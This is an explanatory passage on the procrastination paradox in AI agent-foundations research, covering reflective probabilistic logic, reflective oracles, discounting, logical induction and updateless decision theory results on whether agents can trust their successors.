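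The small uncertainty about exact values lets the logic handle sentences that refer to themselves. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact by reflection. That fact is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the logic would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3, and the logic gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that P('G') is slightly below 0.3.

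The logic also provides a kind of assurance of its own consistency that Gödel's second theorem rules out for ordinary theories. It assigns "0 = 1" a probability of 0, so by reflection it assigns probability 1 to the statement that its probability for "0 = 1" is below 0.01.

Christiano and the others used a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist. The theorem gives no way to calculate them, so an agent could not yet run the logic.

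### Nearly certain of a press that never comes

In 2014 Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox returns in this logic. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the result appears in a short report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*.

The reflection principle is enough to produce a simple version of the paradox. Suppose there is an endless line of agents. Let Lᵢ be the sentence "an agent after agent i presses the button", and let P(Lᵢ) be the probability the logic assigns to it. Agent i waits if P(Lᵢ) is at least 0.99 and presses otherwise. Now suppose that P(Lᵢ) is below 0.99 for some i.

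1. If an agent after i + 1 presses, then an agent after i presses. So P(Lᵢ₊₁) is no higher than P(Lᵢ), and is also below 0.99.
2. By reflection, the logic is certain that P('Lᵢ₊₁') is below 0.99.
3. The logic knows the agents' rule, so it is certain that agent i + 1 presses.
4. Agent i + 1 comes after agent i, so P(Lᵢ) is 1, which contradicts the assumption.

P(Lᵢ) is therefore at least 0.99 for every i, and every agent waits. Demanding more confidence does not help, because the same steps work with a threshold of 0.999999.

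If P(Lᵢ) is above the threshold for every i, the logic also assigns probability 1 to each statement of the form "agent i waits". It can also assign a probability near 1 to someone pressing, because its rules constrain only finite combinations of sentences, and ruling out finitely many agents still leaves later ones. Herreshoff's theories stayed consistent in the same way.

*Vingean Reflection* reports that, although the logic is subject to this paradox, nobody knew whether it overcomes the Löbian obstacle. The logic assigns probability 1 to facts about its own probabilities, but an agent also needs to use such facts in general reasoning about its successors. This would require an inner reflection principle, one that holds within the logic itself.

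*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that no coherent logic that satisfies the outer principle can give positive probability to the inner principle and its own coherence together. A logic can satisfy the outer principle and be certain that its probabilities are coherent, and another can be certain of its coherence and satisfy an inner principle. The result rules out the plan that led to the post, which was to start with a small probability for the inner principle and build up more self-trust by repeatedly conditioning on it.

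A commenter there proposed an inner principle with a fixed margin of error ε, to stop the logic from concluding that a press is more than 1 − ε likely. This might block Fallenstein's argument. Someone showed in reply that a similar principle already holds for each sentence separately, but an agent needs a single statement that covers all sentences at once. The same person recalled that Christiano had proved this impossible for small ε. The commenter then asked whether ε could vary from sentence to sentence, but no one in the discussion found a rule for choosing it.

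### The same paradox with a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles grew out of Christiano's logic and allow a shorter version of the argument. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes such an oracle as a device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins. Given a program and a number p, it answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. The program may itself consult the oracle. In borderline cases, such as when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, possibly at random.

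This freedom prevents contradictions. For example, a program can query the oracle about which of its own two possible outputs is more likely and then return the other. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, which makes the two outputs equally likely.

The button needs two families of programs, with one program of each kind for every agent i:

- Aᵢ outputs 1 if agent i presses the button. It asks the oracle about Bᵢ₊₁ with p = 1, presses if the answer is 0, and waits if the answer is 1.
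- Bᵢ outputs 1 if agent i or a later agent presses, that is, if Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1.

Bᵢ uses the oracle to draw an output with the same probabilities that "Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁" would have. If Bᵢ ran Bᵢ₊₁ directly, which ran Bᵢ₊₂ and so on, it would never finish.

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that Aᵢ and Bᵢ output 1. If bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, the oracle must answer 0, so agent i presses and aᵢ = 1. If bᵢ₊₁ is exactly 1, the oracle may answer either way, so aᵢ can be anything.

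Suppose some bᵢ is below 1. Bᵢ outputs 1 whenever Bᵢ₊₁ does, so bᵢ₊₁ is at most bᵢ and is also below 1. Agent i must then press. But if agent i presses, Bᵢ outputs 1 for certain, so bᵢ is 1, which contradicts the assumption. Hence every bᵢ is 1.

Suppose that every bᵢ is 1 and no agent ever presses. Each agent may wait, because the next B is certain to output 1. Each Bᵢ has the same probabilities as "Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁", as required, because Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1. All the conditions hold, so a reflective oracle can treat an eventual press as certain even though no agent ever presses. Other patterns of behaviour also satisfy the conditions.

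| Chance that each agent presses if the button reaches it | Actual chance of a press | Chance according to B₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every agent | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 for every agent | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 for every agent | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the chance that nobody presses is 3/4 · 8/9 · 15/16 · …, which tends to 1/2. B₁ gives the wrong probability because the B programs are defined only in terms of one another. When no agent presses, the definition reduces to bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁, which holds whether the probabilities are all 1 or all 0. If there were a last agent m, Bₘ₊₁ would output 0, and agent m would have to press.

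The oracle permits endless waiting but does not require it. The same agents might press the button immediately with one oracle and never press it with another, and their programs don't determine which happens.

### How a discount removes the false certainty

Fallenstein suggested allowing only continuous utility functions, for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, and then proving that agents with a reflective oracle act optimally. Leike and colleagues assume a summable discount and the other conditions that guarantee an optimal policy. They do not discuss the button, but their assumptions remove the agent's false certainty that it will press the button later.

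Suppose nobody ever presses the constant button and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of waiting in one cycle must then be 0.9 times its value in the next. If it were 1 now, it would have to be about 1.11 in the next cycle and 2.87 after ten cycles, although no press is ever worth more than 1. Any positive value would eventually exceed 1 in the same way, so the value of waiting must be 0. Without the discount, it could stay at 1 forever.

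Leike and colleagues also give a rule that uses the oracle to choose between two actions. A program outputs 1 with probability

(value of the first action − value of the second + 1)/2,

and the agent asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. Their values are weighted averages of future rewards. With γ = 0.9, pressing now is worth 0.1 on this scale and pressing in the next cycle 0.09, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.505. The oracle must answer 1, and the agent presses. If the two values were equal, as they would be without a discount, the oracle could favour waiting every time.

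With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others, which depend on its own. Leike and colleagues prove that there are policies that are each optimal given the others, and that programs with the oracle can compute them. The agents can therefore reason about others as capable as themselves without an infinite regress. The theorem covers finitely many agents acting at the same time, so it doesn't apply to an endless line of separate successors. Even so, with the discounted constant button, any agent that has the chance presses at once.

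Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the theory to agents that predict their own future actions instead of planning them. They still require the weights to have a finite sum, and they name two common ways to meet this condition: a geometric discount, and weights of 1 up to a fixed horizon and 0 afterwards. Both remove the paradox, but they don't suit a designer who wants a press to count equally in every cycle.

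### Successors that sometimes err

Another proposal relies on successors being imperfect. Each agent takes an action with probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the agent chooses well. A successor therefore always has some chance of not pressing the button. This seems to lower the expected utility of waiting, so that an agent would sooner or later prefer to press the button itself.

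On the undiscounted constant button, however, waiting still costs nothing. Let v be the value of an unpressed button and s the chance that an agent presses it. If the agent does not press, the next one faces the same button, so

v = s · 1 + (1 − s) · v,

which gives v = 1 whenever s is above 0. A successor that fails to press merely leaves the button for another. Pressing and waiting are then equally good, so each agent presses with probability 1/2, and the chance that the button is still unpressed after ten cycles is 1/1,024. Imperfect choice does end the delay here, but only because some agent eventually presses at random. If the chances of pressing shrank quickly along the line, as in the third row of the table, the agents might still never press.

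Waiting lowers the expected reward if an error is permanent. Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of producing a successor that destroys the button. Waiting is then worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses the constant button at once. The risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99. With that discount factor, an agent presses the improving button in cycle 10 and receives 0.9.

This protection disappears if successors become reliable fast enough. Suppose the chance of destroying the button between cycles k and k + 1 is 1/(2k²). In cycle 10 the risk is 0.5%. Pressing then gives a reward of 0.9, while waiting one more cycle gives an expected reward of 0.995 × 10/11, or about 0.905. Waiting is also better in every other cycle, so the agent never presses the improving button. The risk could shrink this way in a line of agents that keep correcting their own faults.

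### Self-trust in logical induction

An agent with limited computing power is also uncertain about mathematics, including what its own program will do after a long calculation. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. Such probabilities are usually required to rule out any set of bets that would be certain to lose the agent money. Logical induction requires only that such bets not be easy to find, as Demski and colleagues explain.

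One of its properties is a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the program supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 0.9, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.9. The property is approximate and holds in the long run. It lets an agent defer to its later beliefs without assuming that they are true, which is much of what an agent that relies on proof cannot do because of the Löbian obstacle.

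Self-trust alone does not rule out endless delay, because it only requires an agent's beliefs at different times to agree. If an agent believed every day that a later press was 99% likely, its beliefs would agree even if nobody ever pressed.

Logical induction also does not specify how an agent should act. Demski and colleagues want to combine it with updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so commitments based on them may be arbitrary. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski to combine the two did not produce a theorem about trust.

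### What expected-utility agents can trust

To get their 2025 results, Demski and colleagues set aside limits on computing power. They say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. They study two versions of updateless decision theory, both devised by Wei Dai.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Any policy that involves self-modification is then exactly as good as one that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this proof unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice and never has to rely on a later decision.

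UDT 1.1 handles the constant button correctly because it compares whole policies, and the policy of never pressing is worth 0. On the improving button, it has no best policy to choose.

UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, based on what it expects to choose in response to the others, which can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose someone offers the agent a green and a red button twice, erasing its memory of the first choice in between but telling it which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects to choose red on the other attempt, it chooses red on this one too, and gets $5 instead of $10.

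Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good as the agent's. With this condition and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They say the agent's trust here rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

The constant button shows that this theorem does not ensure that an agent gets anything done. Suppose an agent waits in every cycle, always certain that it will press later. It values pressing and waiting equally at 1, so pressing looks at least as good as what it does, and the theorem's condition holds. The agent would see no advantage in a device that forced it to press in the next cycle, because it is already certain that it will press later. It therefore has no wish to change itself, as the theorem guarantees,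 but it never presses.

A further theorem makes the agent reason about its own decisions. It has five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- A self-modification is worth as much as an action that looks the same from outside, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions it will take.
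- The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, chosen separately, is also its part of the best pair of responses to two.
- The agent expects its future maximizing choice to do at least as well as the best option it can evaluate now.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also assumes an agent that can take expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's logic could make this precise, but no computer could run the result.

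They expect that the limit on self-modification can be relaxed but not removed, since a learning agent never sees all the consequences of changing itself permanently. The undiscounted button has the same difficulty, because no finite amount of experience shows that a policy of waiting has failed. For agents with limited computing power, they conjecture that logical induction with additional rules would allow a similar theorem. Under one such rule, an agent that believes a general statement also believes its instances. The paradox involves the reverse step, from the instances to the general statement, because an agent sure that each particular successor waits still does not conclude that they all do.

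### Whether an infinite line of agents matters

Critics object that the agents' argument lacks a base case. Each agent shows that the button will be pressed if the next agent is right, but no agent establishes independently that it will be pressed. The remedy is a well-founded order of successors, meaning one with no infinite descending chain. For example, the agents might live in a finite universe, or the first agent might give its successor a whole number and require each later agent to pass on a smaller one. The agent that receives 0 cannot pass the task on, so it presses the button.

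Such an order does not require the designer to set the number of agents in advance. The first agent could let its successor pick any starting number once the successor knows more about the task. But the line of agents must still end, as it does after seven rewrites when it starts from T₇. Restarting the count whenever it ran low would make the line endless again.

Critics also ask whether anything like this could happen in a finite setting. *Vingean Reflection* describes a case that comes close. An agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself take some action in the same situation. The copy acts only on proof that an action is safe, so the agent might save time by taking the same action. A commenter pointed out that this reasoning fails if a perfect predictor tells the agent that it is about to take a certain action. The agent infers that the action must be safe, since it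 takes only safe actions, and takes it. The same inference would justify any action, including a disastrous one, in a single step and without any version of the agent having checked it. The summary now specifies that the copy must have reached its decision on its own, or at the end of a chain of copies that has a beginning.

Defenders of the paradox reply that a person sees at once that the button will stay unpressed unless someone presses it now. They argue that if a formal agent misses this, its designers have not yet captured the human reasoning they would want to rely on in other cases. One defender traced this reply to a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes as a study of how to make an agent reason reliably about its future versions. The intuition is correct when every agent runs the same program in the same situation, because an agent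 that waits once will then always wait. It is weaker when successors differ, because a person may have good reason to leave a task to someone better informed, and a rule of never delegating would lose that benefit.

The other reply is that some worthwhile goals may have no deadline. One defender thought that continuous utility would probably solve the paradox but doubted that people should want it. Under a continuous utility function, a flourishing civilization achieves almost all of its possible value by some date, even if it then dies out. With a discount factor of 0.999999 per year, everything after the first 10 million years carries less than 0.005% of the total weight. Someone who cares whether civilization survives beyond that date would find this unacceptable.

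This is a good reason against discounting every goal, but the goal of survival does not need a discount. An agent with that goal, or with the goal "do not destroy the world", can trust its successors if they use Fallenstein and Christiano's endless sequence of sound theories. The harder case is a goal that is equally valuable whenever it is achieved.
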